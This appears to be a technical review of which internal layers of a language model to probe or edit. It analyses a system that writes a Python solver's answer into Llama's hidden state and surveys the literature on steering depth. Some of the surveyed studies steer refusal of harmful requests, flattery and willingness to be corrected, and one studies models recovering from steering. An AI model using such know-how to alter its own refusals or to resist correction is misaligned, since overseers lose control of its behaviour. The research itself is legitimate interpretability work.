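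Probes can also miss values that are present. Merin wrote sets of ten prompts that differed in a single digit, so any difference between their states had to come from that digit. A probe that compared the states within a set identified the digit at the last token with average accuracy of 79% to 88% in three of the four models tested, and higher in the fourth. An ordinary probe, applied to one prompt at a time, reached at most 52% even after training on about 45,000 questions. So the model may have computed an intermediate result even in the arithmetic problems where the logit lens didn't show one.

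In other cases, the intermediate result may be absent. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions that required following one link in a text and then retrieving a birth year. Guessing among the three people in the text would give 33.3% accuracy, and most models stayed close to that even after training on a trillion tokens. Only transformers with 8 billion parameters did better, at about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage. A model that can't reliably combine two facts in front of it may answer some questions about famous people correctly from memorised associations, without representing a bridge entity that could be edited.

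A small model trained on two-hop questions can have a much clearer boundary between the hops. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the bridge entity was prominent by layer 5, which it identifies as the transition between them. But even a model that performs the steps in order may not perform each one at a fixed depth. In the model trained to reason without writing, the result of the second step began to rise sharply at layer 20 in three-step problems and at layer 23 in four-step problems. An edit at layer 21 might therefore change that result in the shorter problem but come too early in the longer one. The month questions avoid this difficulty because they all have the same wording and number of steps.

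### Steps spread over written tokens

A model that writes out its reasoning as a chain of thought doesn't have to fit all the steps into one pass, because a result from an upper layer can return to the bottom of the network as text. Successive steps can then happen in the same layers at different token positions. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), probes read the model's result for each written calculation at its equals sign. Their accuracy rose sharply between layers 15 and 20, regardless of the step.

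It is less clear whether models compute some of these results before they start writing. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) used probes to argue that models compute them while writing the chain. Merin tested a version of this claim with problems such as *a* = *k* + *b*, where *b* is the sum or difference of two digits. When the model had to give the value of *a* without writing a chain, Merin replaced the states at every layer for the five positions between *b*'s equation and the token before the answer. If those positions carried *b* to the answer, this should have changed the answer. The answer changed as predicted in only 0.2% to 0.3% of cases, compared with 88% to 90% when Merin replaced the states of one of the original numbers. This agrees with the paper's claim, but Merin's tests couldn't establish what happens when the model does write a chain.

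Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, examined what a single state from a written chain contains. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% with a chain and 8.7% when told to give only the answer. The researchers copied the state of one token in the chain to the last position of the answer-only prompt, at the same layer. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one such patch led to the right answer, even though many of the original chains had ended in a wrong answer.

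This figure is weak evidence about any particular site because the researchers tried every token of the chain at about half the layers, or thousands of patches for a typical problem. The average success rate was 32.7% at layer 17, the best layer, and 18.2% at layer 5, the worst. When they replaced the states behind successful patches with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% of the patches still worked, so some of the effect comes merely from disturbing the model.

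Many successful patches also made the model write out its working, despite the instruction not to, instead of delivering a finished answer. When the model wrote a full solution, it was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% when it gave only a number. States from verbs worked in 41.8% of cases and states from calculated results in only 19.2%. States from the first quarter of the chain, before most of the arithmetic, worked better than those from the last quarter. One would expect the opposite if the patches mainly transferred intermediate results. When the model could write fewer than 25 new tokens, states from the end of the chain did best, presumably because they were closer to containing the answer. But finding them required searching at least 50 combinations of position and layer.

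*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) reports a follow-up on 25 tasks that changed one state at layer 29 of Llama 3.1 8B. For each question, Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the chain-of-thought states whose patches had worked, subtracted half the average of those whose patches had failed, and rotated the last state of the answer-only prompt to point in the resulting direction. Accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, above the 69% the model reached with a chain of thought, and the model wrote an average of 19 tokens instead of 197.

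Sorting the patches required the right answer to each question, so one could not expect to score 85% on new questions. A direction averaged over all the questions in a task gave no improvement. The experiment does show how much writing out intermediate steps changes the choice of depth. After layer 29, Llama has at most three layers left in that pass, too few for a long calculation. On questions that required a long calculation, the model wrote short intermediate steps, and each new token gave it another pass through 32 layers.

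## Writing a symbolic solver's answer into one layer

A short Python program can compute 842² mod 910 correctly, so one way to get the right answer from a language model is to run the program during the model's forward pass and write the result, 74, into its internal state. Dhanraj and Eliasmith (2025) did this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs using Neurosymbolic Representations*. Their system reads the question from the last token's state at layer 17, computes the answer in Python and writes it into the same state. The model then answered more than 90% of questions correctly on most of the tasks they trained the system for, but only 58.9% on square modulo (x² mod y).

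They suggest that square modulo is harder because it takes two steps, and that writing at a single layer may not be enough to steer such a computation. If so, the low score would be direct evidence about depth. But the system can fail at reading the question or at writing the answer, and the score alone doesn't show which happened.

### How one vector holds a question

The Python code takes the digits and the name of the task as input, but the model has a vector of 4,096 numbers. Dhanraj and Eliasmith translate between them with a vector symbolic algebra (VSA), a way to store symbols and their roles in one vector. A VSA stores several items together by adding their vectors, and it attaches a value to a role, such as 8 to "hundreds digit", by binding the two vectors. The dot product of two vectors measures their similarity.

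In the type of VSA they use, binding is circular convolution. For two vectors x and y of length d,

(x ⊛ y)_i = Σ_j x_j y_{((i−j) mod d)+1},

where j runs from 1 to d. Take d = 4 and y = (0, 1, 0, 0). Binding (5, 6, 7, 8) with y gives (8, 5, 6, 7), which moves every entry one place to the right and the last entry to the front. Unbinding reverses this by binding with the pseudo-inverse

y† = (y_1, y_d, y_{d−1}, …, y_2),

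which keeps the first entry of y and reverses the order of the rest. Here y† = (0, 0, 0, 1). Binding with it moves every entry three more places, which brings back (5, 6, 7, 8).

The system's vectors have 2,048 entries with random values, so binding scrambles a vector instead of merely shifting it. In the question about 842² mod 910, the first number becomes

a = hundreds ⊛ 8 + tens ⊛ 4 + ones ⊛ 2,

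and the second becomes b in the same way, from the digits 9, 1 and 0. The vector for the whole question is then

x = first ⊛ a + second ⊛ b + task ⊛ square_modulo.

Every word and digit in these formulas stands for a vector. To find the hundreds digit of the second number, the system computes hundreds† ⊛ (second† ⊛ x) and picks the digit whose vector is most similar to the result. When x is expanded into its seven terms, this operation turns the term containing 9 into something close to the vector for 9 and the other six into noise. Two random vectors of length 1 with 2,048 entries typically have a dot product of about 0.02, so the six noise terms together contribute about 0.05, compared with about 1 for the right digit.

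Each digit's vector is built by binding copies of the vector for 1 with circular convolution (⊛), so the digits are not independent random vectors. The vector for 3, for example, is 1 ⊛ 1 ⊛ 1. Dhanraj and Eliasmith (2025) explain in the January version of *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs via Neurosymbolic Representations* that this scales well only if the vector for 1 is unitary, meaning all its frequency components have size 1. A Fourier transform turns circular convolution into ordinary multiplication of these components. If one component of 1 is at angle φ on a circle, the same component of 3 is at 3φ. Each digit is therefore a set of points on many circles, much like the numbers in small networks that learn modular addition, and binding 3 with 4 gives 7. However, the system does its arithmetic in Python rather than by binding these vectors.

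### One forward pass, step by step

When the model reaches layer 17, the system does the following:

1. An encoder, which is a single matrix, turns the last token's state into a VSA vector.
2. The system unbinds the problem type and compares the result with the vectors for the eight tasks in its training. If the highest similarity is not above 0.8, the system changes nothing and the model continues as usual.
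3. Otherwise, the system unbinds the six digits and runs the Python function for the best-matching task.
4. It stores the answer in a new vector s. For 74, this is hundreds ⊛ 0 + tens ⊛ 7 + ones ⊛ 4.
5. A decoder, which is a second matrix D, turns s into 4,096 numbers, and the system averages them with the original state: h̃ = 0.5h + 0.5Ds.

The layers above then run normally on h̃. The read and write sites are the same here, although the method doesn't require this.

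Dhanraj and Eliasmith describe reading the state just before layer 17 in their text, but just after it in their algorithm. The algorithm counts layers from 1, so if the text counts from 0, both refer to the state after seventeen layers. In addition problems, attention has just brought the numbers to the last position by that point.

They trained the encoder to minimise the distance between its output and the correct VSA vector. A single matrix can do this because binding is linear when one of the two vectors is fixed, as the role vectors are. The matrix can't create information, so they conclude that Llama already represents the two numbers and the operation separately. As with any probe, the result doesn't show that the model uses them in this form.

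The threshold of 0.8 keeps the system from interfering with other tasks. For "What is 920 mod 895?", the similarity to the modulo task was 1.03, and no other task exceeded 0.07. For an integer division question, a type the encoder had not seen in training, the best match was also modulo, with a similarity of only 0.57. Questions about philosophy, history and five other non-mathematical topics stayed below the threshold.

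The decoder needed two rounds of training. In the first, it learned to turn the encoder's output back into the original state. The encoder's output represents a question, so a decoder trained only this way would write 74 as if it were part of a question. In the second round, Dhanraj and Eliasmith ran the whole model with the edit applied and adjusted the decoder to make the correct answer more likely, while keeping Llama frozen. The decoder could therefore learn to write whatever vector made the upper layers produce the right token.

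Because D is linear, the vector it writes for 74 is the sum

D(hundreds ⊛ 0) + D(tens ⊛ 7) + D(ones ⊛ 4).

The decoder therefore builds the states for all thousand possible answers from 30 learned vectors, one for each digit in each place, rather than looking up a separate vector for each answer. In the published algorithm, s contains only the number, so the decoder writes the same vector for 74 whether it is a product, a remainder or the remainder of a square.

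### The published scores

Each test question used two numbers from 0 to 999. Dhanraj and Eliasmith reduced longer results modulo 1000, so that every answer fitted into one of Llama's tokens. They compared the system with three alternatives:

- the unmodified model, answering in one pass after two solved examples;
- the unmodified model with an instruction to explain its reasoning step by step;
- low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning method, which here added a trainable module with about as many parameters at the same layer.

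The percentages of correct answers on 2,000 test questions, from a single run of each method, were:

| Task | With solver | Unmodified | Step by step | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x mod y | 98.7 | 53.5 | 69.7 | 51.5 |
| xy mod 1000 | 95.6 | 1.1 | 25.3 | 4.5 |
| Greatest common divisor | 94.2 | 62.6 | 93.2 | 74.5 |
| Least common multiple, mod 1000 | 87.3 | 2.5 | 10.8 | 2.0 |
| x² mod y | 58.9 | 7.0 | 32.7 | 5.5 |
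| Bitwise AND | 91.2 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| Bitwise XOR | 99.4 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| Bitwise OR | 97.6 | 4.4 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| Addition (not in training) | 98.2 | 100.0 | 78.8 | 46.5 |
| Integer division (not in training) | 97.4 | 95.2 | 94.3 | 72.0 |

The bitwise tasks compare two numbers digit by digit in binary. XOR, for example, puts a 1 wherever the two digits differ.

Over the eight trained tasks, the system averages 90.4%, compared with 17.6% for the unmodified model, 30.8% for step-by-step reasoning and 20.7% for LoRA. Dhanraj and Eliasmith report that it solves 15.4 times as many problems as the alternatives, but that figure averages the ratios for separate tasks, so tasks where an alternative scores near zero dominate it. The system also has a calculator, which the alternatives lack. Python gets the arithmetic right whenever its inputs are right, while LoRA had to learn the arithmetic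 from examples.

The unmodified model's 53.5% on x mod y is weak evidence that it can compute remainders, because a model could get most of that score by repeating the first number. In about half the questions, x is smaller than y, so the remainder is x, as in 842 mod 910 = 842.

### Does the second step cause the failures?

Dhanraj and Eliasmith describe square modulo as "two-hop reasoning" and suggest that this makes it hard to steer through one decoder. They also suggest that the task's complexity may explain the lower score on least common multiples. But in square modulo, Python has already squared the number and taken the remainder before the system writes anything, so the model has no second step to perform.

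The decoder writes the same vector for 74 in every task, including square modulo, and in other tasks the upper layers nearly always turn such vectors into the right token. If writing is harder for square modulo, the difficulty must come from what the edit leaves in place, which is half of the original state at the last position and all of the states at the other positions.

The remnants of 842 and 910, still present at half strength, could affect the answer because the layers above may go on combining them. The written vector depends only on the answer, so it can't contain a correction for each pair of numbers. However, this applies to every task. The unmodified model is also more confidently wrong about XOR than about square modulo. Its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the right answer, is 10.6 on XOR and 5.1 on square modulo, while guessing evenly among a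 thousand numbers would give 6.9. An edit that overrides the model's own answer on 99.4% of XOR questions should therefore be strong enough for square modulo.

The scores also don't fall as the number of steps rises. The usual way to compute XOR has three steps: convert both numbers to binary, compare them and convert the result back. The system gets 95.6% of products modulo 1000 right, and these need a multiplication and then a remainder, just as square modulo does. Llama may not use these textbook methods, but there is little sign that it has a working two-step procedure for square modulo that the edit could disrupt. It answers only 7.0% of those questions correctly in one pass, and 32.7% when it writes out its steps.

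Suppose the upper layers did apply part of such a procedure to the written answer. If they only took the remainder, 74 would stay the same, because 74 mod 910 is 74. If they squared it first, the model would answer 16, since 74² = 5,476 = 6 × 910 + 16. Wrong answers produced this way would follow a recognisable pattern, but Dhanraj and Eliasmith don't list the wrong answers, so readers can't check for it in the published results.

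### How much could misread digits explain?

Dhanraj and Eliasmith give misread digits as another cause of errors. At layer 17, the encoder gets 0.49% of the ones digits wrong, 1.2% of the tens and 0.57% of the hundreds. A single misread digit usually makes the answer wrong. If the encoder reads 842 as 852, for example, Python correctly computes 852² mod 910 and the system writes 634 instead of 74.

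They don't calculate how much of the shortfall misread digits explain, but their averages allow a rough estimate. Each question contains two digits of each kind, so at most 2 × (0.49 + 1.2 + 0.57) = 4.5% of questions contain a misread digit. Square modulo falls 41.1 percentage points short of a perfect score, and misreadings would explain only about a tenth of that if they were equally common in every task.

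The XOR score shows that they are not equally common. Changing one of two numbers always changes their XOR, so with a score of 99.4%, at most about 0.6% of XOR questions can have contained a misread digit. Other tasks must have had more than their share. The estimate for square modulo depends on how the misreadings are distributed over the eight trained tasks:

| Assumed distribution | Square modulo questions lost | Share of the shortfall |
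|---|---|---|
| Equal in every task | 4.5% | 11% |
| In proportion to each task's failures | 19% | 47% |
| All in square modulo | 36% | 88% |

The true figure could be close to zero, because the other seven tasks have enough failures to account for all the misreadings. If the published averages include addition and division, it could also exceed 36% and be as high as 45%, which is more than the whole shortfall. Misread digits could therefore be a minor cause or the main one.

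Comparing Dhanraj and Eliasmith's January version with the later one partly tests whether misread digits explain the failures on square modulo. The January encoder made about twice as many mistakes, misreading 1.0% of ones digits, 2.0% of tens and 1.5% of hundreds. In the later version, the score on OR rose from 86.9% to 97.6% and the score on XOR from 97.3% to 99.4%, as one would expect from better reading. If misread digits had caused nearly all the failures on square modulo, and had halved there too, that score should have risen from 65.3% to over 80%. Instead, it fell by about six points, though with around 200 questions per task, a change of that size could be chance. Either something else causes many of the failures or the encoder didn't improve on this task.

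The gate is a third possible cause. Dhanraj and Eliasmith found that the right task always had the highest similarity, but they don't report how often that similarity exceeded the gate's 0.8 threshold for each task. When it doesn't, the model has to answer on its own, which it does poorly. For the gate to explain the whole score, it would have to stay closed on about 40% of square modulo questions.

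The losses suggest that this is not the main problem. With the solver, the average loss on square modulo is 2.8. Nearly all of that must come from the failed questions, at about 6.7 each, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.1% on the right answer. When the unmodified model fails, it gives the right answer a probability of about 0.4%. A closed gate would leave that probability unchanged. Writing a wrong number would lower it, but writing the right number badly might too.

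Dhanraj and Eliasmith report neither of two experiments that could separate the encoder's reading errors from the decoder's writing errors. Researchers could score the system only on questions where the encoder read all six digits correctly, or they could skip the encoder and give the decoder the true answer.

### Square modulo from a single write site

Results from a smaller model are clearer evidence against the two-step explanation. Dhanraj and Eliasmith also applied the method to Llama 3.2 1B, which has about an eighth as many parameters, and raised its square modulo score from 5% to 83%, again by writing to one layer. The system scored lower on XOR (79%), least common multiples (70%) and OR (67%). Square modulo is therefore not always the hardest task to steer from one layer, and the order of difficulty changes between models.

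Dhanraj (2025) tested a better encoder in *Integrating Symbolic Reasoning into Large Language Models*, a thesis that includes this work. The original encoder reads only the last token's state, so it depends on the model having gathered all the information there. The new one is a four-layer transformer that reads the states of every token in the question. It has about as many parameters as the original (9.4 million compared with 8.4 million). The decoder design and the Python functions stayed the same.

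Dhanraj trained both encoders on only 1,000 questions, with several wordings for each task, such as "842^2 mod 910" and "Compute 842 squared modulo 910". The original encoder did best at layer 17 and the new one at layer 2, so Dhanraj used those layers for both reading and writing. The scores on the trained tasks were:

| Task | Unmodified | Original encoder, layer 17 | New encoder, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
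| x mod y | 50.0% | 69.6% | 87.0% |
| xy mod 1000 | 4.8% | 23.8% | 100% |
| Greatest common divisor | 73.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Least common multiple, mod 1000 | 0% | 24.1% | 100% |
| x² mod y | 8.3% | 8.3% | 100% |
| Bitwise AND | 3.1% | 43.8% | 100% |
| Bitwise XOR | 7.5% | 75.0% | 100% |
| Bitwise OR | 7.7% | 46.2% | 76.9% |

With the original encoder, the solver didn't improve accuracy on square modulo. Dhanraj attributes this to misread digits, which were more common on square modulo than on most other tasks. This supports the idea that misreadings in the earlier experiment were also concentrated on square modulo, though the encoder in that experiment had more training data and only one wording per task. Across all tasks in this experiment, the original encoder misread an average of 0.59 digits per three-digit number, compared with 0.032 for the new encoder.

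With the new encoder, accuracy on square modulo rose to 100%, although the system still wrote the answer at one position in one layer. The test probably had very few questions. A score of 8.3% is one in twelve, so all three results would fit a test of 12 questions. Even so, a system with a true accuracy of 58.9% would answer all 12 correctly less than once in 500 attempts, while one with a true accuracy of 83% would do so about once in nine.

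Dhanraj changed both the layer and the encoder, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from better reading rather than writing earlier. Still, the result shows that one write site can be enough for square modulo. Layer 2 is also far below the layers where attention brings the numbers of a sum to the last position. The vector for 74 evidently survived about thirty more layers of processing, which the decoder's training had taken into account.

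The result on the simpler task, x mod y, was worse, at 87.0%. Dhanraj notes that the encoder's accuracy on this task was above 99% and suggests that the model's own method for finding remainders is hard to steer by changing one state at one layer. This repeats the earlier conjecture, but for a one-step task. Since the two-step task succeeded, a difficulty specific to two-step tasks can't explain these results.

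The system's errors on x mod y may need little explanation. The three scores are consistent with a test of 46 questions, of which the system got 40 right. If the encoder reads each digit correctly 99% of the time, about 6% of questions contain at least one misread digit, which could account for around three of the six failures.

If the remaining failures are not chance, they could come from the model's tendency to repeat the first number, which gives the right remainder half the time. A write at layer 2 happens before attention brings that number to the last position, where it could interfere with the written answer. By layer 17, where the main experiment wrote its answer and scored 98.7%, attention has probably already done this. But the main experiment also used a different encoder, more training data and a single wording, so it doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

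### The untested choice of write layer

Dhanraj and Eliasmith chose layer 17 because the encoder's error was lowest there. They also measured the decoder's error in reconstructing the original states, which rose steadily with depth, so the lowest layers would have been best by that measure. Neither error measures how often the model answers correctly after an edit, which is what matters when choosing a layer to write to.

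The paper reports complete tests of the 8B system only at layer 17, and the thesis reports them only at layers 17 and 2. The curves in Dhanraj's section "Performance versus Intervention Layer" show the encoder's error, not the model's answers. No published experiment varies the write layer while keeping everything else the same.

The trained weights that vdhanraj released on Hugging Face as *neurosymbolic-llm* are consistent with this. One decoder for the 8B model takes up 16.8 megabytes. The file from the first round of training is 554 megabytes, enough for 33 decoders, or about one per layer. The file from the second round, in which the decoder learns to produce correct answers, is 16.8 megabytes, enough for one. The files for the 1B model show the same pattern. The researchers may have tried other layers in the second round without releasing those decoders.

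The new encoder would make such an experiment easier. The original encoder reads the question at layer 17, so the system can't write an answer to any earlier layer. With the new one, researchers could keep reading at layer 2 and vary only the layer they write to, from layer 2 to the top of the network. They would have to retrain the decoder for each layer, because a vector that produces 74 when written at layer 2 might not do so at layer 20.

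Since the January version, Dhanraj and Eliasmith have proposed a different remedy, with several decoders writing at different layers. Dhanraj did not build them for the thesis, citing the extra computing power they would need. Dhanraj and Eliasmith (2026) presented *Scalable Neurosymbolic LLM Reasoning via Multi-Token Encoding* at a workshop in August. Its abstract describes the encoder that reads every token, repeats the thesis's average scores over all ten tasks (93.1%, compared with 53.6% for the original encoder) and reports added experiments with four-digit and six-digit numbers, but it doesn't mention the multiple decoders.

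The thesis describes giving every decoder the same solution vector, so the decoders would repeat the answer at several depths instead of supplying the square at one and the remainder at another. A higher score on square modulo would therefore not show that the model needs a separate edit for each step.

### Writing something other than the answer

One experiment in the thesis does leave work for the model after the edit. In the game of 24, a player combines four numbers to make 24. With 3, 6, 6 and 11, Llama might guess 3 × 6 + 6 − 11, which is 13. Dhanraj stored each wrong guess as a VSA vector, with one expression nested inside another, and combined the guesses in a memory vector,

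memory = Σ_i attempt_i ⊛ guess_i.

A decoder wrote this memory into layer 17 on the next attempt. The prompt didn't contain the earlier guesses, so the model had to use the written vector to avoid repeating them. The model also had to find a new expression and write it out over several tokens.

Dhanraj trained the decoder by reinforcement learning, with a maximum reward of 13 for a correct solution. The average reward rose as high as 6 and exceeded the unmodified model's after about 200 problems. But the unmodified model had received no training on the game, so the decoder may have learned to push Llama towards better expressions in general, whatever the memory contained. Giving the trained decoder an empty memory or the guesses from a different problem would test this. Dhanraj describes the results as preliminary and plans further comparisons.

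## How the depth of an intervention is chosen

The best evidence on how depth changes the effect of an edit comes from steering, where researchers have compared the results of intervening at different layers. Nobody has published such a comparison for a solver's answer. Most of the researchers wanted to change a model's tone, opinions or willingness to refuse a request, and a few pushed it towards a particular word. In these comparisons, nobody changed an intermediate value and checked that the model carried out the next step. The results show how much the choice of layer matters and which ways of choosing it are unreliable, but the best layer for making a model sound joyful may be a poor one for writing in a value such as 842².

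### Too early and too late

An edit made too early can reach layers that can't yet use it, as would happen in the month questions if a sum were written before the layer 18 MLP. If the edit is made too late, few layers remain to act on it, or the remaining layers no longer use the edited position.

A layer can be too late for an intervention at one position but early enough at another. A vision-language model, for example, turns a picture into a series of vectors and processes them at their own positions, next to the text. In *Line of Sight* (2025), steering at those positions had less effect in deeper layers. Setting all the image vectors to zero in an early layer ruined the model's output, but doing so after layer 12 hardly affected its coherence, apparently because the necessary information had already reached the text positions.

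Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, measured how hard it is to steer Gemma 2, an open model from Google, at different depths. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split a model's activations into thousands of features, each with its own direction. They chose features related to refusing harmful requests and added each direction at increasing strengths, up to 20. They then recorded the smallest strength that raised the refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points. Some features never reached that threshold:

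| Model | Layer | Depth | Features that never reached the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 20 | 77% | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22 | 85% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 | 48% | 3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36 | 86% | 46% |

Khan and colleagues left the results for layer 24 of the 2B model (92% depth) out of their main analysis because so much of the text became incoherent. In Llama 3.1 8B, all 300 features reached the threshold at both depths tested (47% and 72%), though the intervention had to be slightly stronger at the deeper layer.

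The upper layers of Gemma 2 may still be steerable, even though the effect fades there. Many of the features that failed at layer 36 changed the refusal rate when the researchers pushed hard in the opposite direction, so a larger positive push might also have worked. Each layer also has its own autoencoder, so the comparison across depths is between different sets of features.

Late edits can also fail by damaging the text. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) describes steering a model towards more demanding kinds of thinking, such as analysis rather than recall. At layers 5 and 10, the edit sometimes seemed to change how the model interpreted the task. At layers 15 and 20, the text often stopped making sense even though a probe still detected the intended shift, so the probe alone would have suggested that the edit had worked.

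Some edits, however, should be made at a late layer. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, steered Gemma 2 2B from London towards Paris. At layer 22 of 26, the model completed "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". At layer 13, the same method had no effect. Naming a different city requires little further computation, so the edit can be made close to the output, whereas a value that later layers must divide by 910 has to be edited earlier.

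### Repair by later layers

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that when they disabled one layer of a language model, later layers changed their outputs and made up for part of the loss. They called this the "Hydra effect". If later layers can also counteract an added vector, an early edit may fail even when the researcher added the right vector in the right place.

*Stories in Space* (2026) reports that adding a probe's direction at a single layer did not change the model's behaviour. Probes at different layers showed that the edit was present where the researchers made it but gone a few layers later. When they steered a range of layers instead, the shift lasted to the output.

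The researchers attribute this to self-repair, but the readings could fall for a simpler reason, without any layer opposing the edit. Later layers add their own vectors, and the probes at those layers may measure different directions. Comparing what each later layer writes along the original direction, with and without steering, would help separate the two explanations.

A model can also recover from steering partway through an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) prompted Llama 3.3 70B to explain how to calculate probability while steering it towards a feature for body positions. The model described standing, sitting and lying, wrote that it had made a mistake, and returned to probability, although the steering continued at every token. Across 4,877 steered answers, it restarted and improved its answer in 3.8%.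 Four smaller models did so in less than 1%. Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 answers.

Much of this recovery seems to come from the model reading its own text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model on the same prompts. Steering evidently makes recovery harder, and the restart can be explained without a special detector of tampering.

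Staying on topic after a restart is harder to explain. The steered model's continuations scored 8.7 for relevance with no text before them and 30.4 after on-topic text from an unsteered run. The text it wrote after its own restarts scored 54.5, but that score is biased upward because it includes only cases in which the model recovered.

The choice of layer affects how far these results generalise. The 70B model's features came from an autoencoder trained on layer 50 of 80, but McKenzie and colleagues steered at layer 33 because recovery was clearer there. They suggest that an earlier edit leaves more layers to process and correct it. They also acknowledge that choosing the layer after seeing results could introduce bias. In Gemma 2 27B, they preferred layer 22 to layer 34 because the model recovered more often. The 3.8% rate was therefore measured at a depth that favours recovery. They steered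 the smaller models at relative depths of 48% to 62% and the 70B model at 41%, so depth might also account for some of the difference between models.

This kind of recovery takes several tokens. A model that answers 842² mod 910 with the single token "74" has no later tokens in which to correct the answer, so only repair within the forward pass could undo the edit.

### The best layer to read and the best layer to write

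There is little reason to expect a probe's accuracy and an edit's influence to peak at the same layer. A probe can work wherever the information is present, and information often remains readable right up to the output. To steer the model, a vector written into the activations has to be in a form that later layers use, with enough of those layers left to use it.

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, measured both at every layer of three models that accept text, sound and images. The quantity they read and wrote was emotion. For reading, they trained linear probes on one type of input, such as audio, and tested them on another. For writing, they added an emotion's direction v at one layer,

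h̃ = h + 0.12‖h‖v,

and used a separate classifier to score the emotion in the generated text. Scaling by the length of the state, ‖h‖, keeps the relative size of the push the same at every depth. The best layers, counted from 0, were:

| Model | Number of layers | Best for reading | Best for writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 |

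In the Qwen model, steering towards joy at layer 27 raised the classifier's probability of joy by 0.02, the same as a random direction. Steering at layer 18 raised it by 0.15, about seven times as much. The 26-fold difference that Wang and colleagues emphasise compares layer 27 with edits at four layers at once, so it mixes the effect of depth with the effect of editing more layers.

The best layers for reading and for writing only partly mismatch. The experiment had two criteria for a mismatch, set in advance, and meeting either was enough: a correlation below 0.30 between the reading and writing curves, or peaks at least five layers apart. The peaks were seven to ten layers apart, but the correlations were between 0.36 and 0.55. Layers that are good for reading thus tend to be somewhat better for writing, even though the single best reading layer can be useless for writing.

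They also conclude that the best writing layer always falls in the same band, between 48% and 74% of the way up. Three models are too few to establish that, because three depths chosen at random would fall within a band that narrow about one time in six. Steering MiniCPM towards joy at four layers also had almost no effect, so the location of its peak may mean little.

To explain the gap, Wang and colleagues propose that the effect of steering at layer l is proportional to

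max(0, probe(l) − θ) × max(0, l_max − l − τ).

The first factor requires the probe's accuracy to exceed a threshold θ, and the second requires more than τ layers to remain, so the formula expresses the trade-off between intervening too early and too late. With θ and τ fitted separately to each model, the formula correctly placed the peak at layer 20 in Qwen, but placed it at layer 16 instead of 15 in Phi-4 and at layer 10 instead of 19 in MiniCPM. Because two adjustable numbers were fitted to only one peak in each model, the failure in MiniCPM is more informative than the successes in the other two.

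Training can determine whether the best layers for steering differ from the best layers for probing. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) compares two diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. The models have the same architecture but different training objectives. In one, probes did best at layer 8 and steering at layers 5 to 7. In the other, steering shifted the output by 90.8 percentage points at layers 8 to 10 and by 38.8 points at layers 5 to 7, and there was no gap between the best layers for probing and steering. A rule such as "steer a few layers before the best probe" therefore can't hold in general.

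An intervention can also fail because of its direction rather than its layer. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of syntax, adding a probe's direction did not change the model's behaviour at any strength. Replacing the whole state with one from another example did change it at particular layers, and the pattern differed between base models and models trained to follow instructions. A researcher who had tried only the probe's direction might have wrongly concluded that the layer was the problem.

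The closest test with arithmetic is Billa's, on one-step problems such as "2 + 5 =". The edit pushed Gemma 2 2B towards answering "9". A small non-linear probe decoded the correct answer to 88% of the problems at layer 18, and its accuracy stayed between 85% and 90% in every later layer. The logit lens decoded no correct answers at layer 18 and did best at layer 23, with 69%. Steering also worked best at layer 23, but probe accuracy gives no reason to prefer that layer to any of the five before it. Because "9" is the final answer, the experiment doesn't show where to write a value that the model has yet to use.

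### What the selection rules measure

The common rules for choosing a layer differ in whether they involve changing the model's states at all:

| Rule | What it measures | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest probe or encoder loss | How well a trained map reads the quantity | One trained map per layer |
| Highest logit-lens accuracy | How often the output matrix already gives the answer | One pass per prompt, no training |
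| Highest interchange intervention accuracy | How often patching a variable has the predicted effect | One learned subspace per site |
| Largest effect in a sweep | How much steering changes the output | Steered runs for every layer and strength |
| Geometric score | How the differences between contrasting examples are arranged | One pass per example, no steered runs |

Dhanraj and Eliasmith chose layer 17 by encoder loss. This is a sensible way to choose a layer to read from, but the mismatch between reading and writing is a reason to doubt that this method also finds the best layer to write to.

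Billa recommends the logit lens. The score of a layer is

A(l) = share of prompts for which the top token of W_U · norm(h_l) is correct.

One ordinary forward pass provides the states at every layer, so in a 32-layer model the rule takes about a thirtieth of the compute needed to try steering at each one. In Gemma 2 2B, the rule found the best steering layer for three of five groups of tasks and an almost equally good one for a fourth. For geography, it pointed three layers above the best one, and steering there had only 0.1% of its best effect. The tuned lens did worse on four of the five groups. For arithmetic, it pointed to layer 25 instead of 23, and steering at layer 25 slightly reduced the probability of the target answer.

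The rule works because steering towards a word succeeds when the output matrix turns the added vector into that word. It therefore covers final answers but does not cover values that the model uses and never outputs.

### Sweeping the layers

A full sweep avoids these assumptions by measuring the effect directly. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used one to steer four models on seven behaviours, including flattery, refusal and willingness to be corrected. Each test question offered two answers, one of which matched the behaviour. If ΔB(α, l) is the change in the average probability of the matching answer after steering at layer l with strength α, the score of the layer is

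G(l) = max_{α>0} ΔB(α, l) + max_{α<0} [−ΔB(α, l)],

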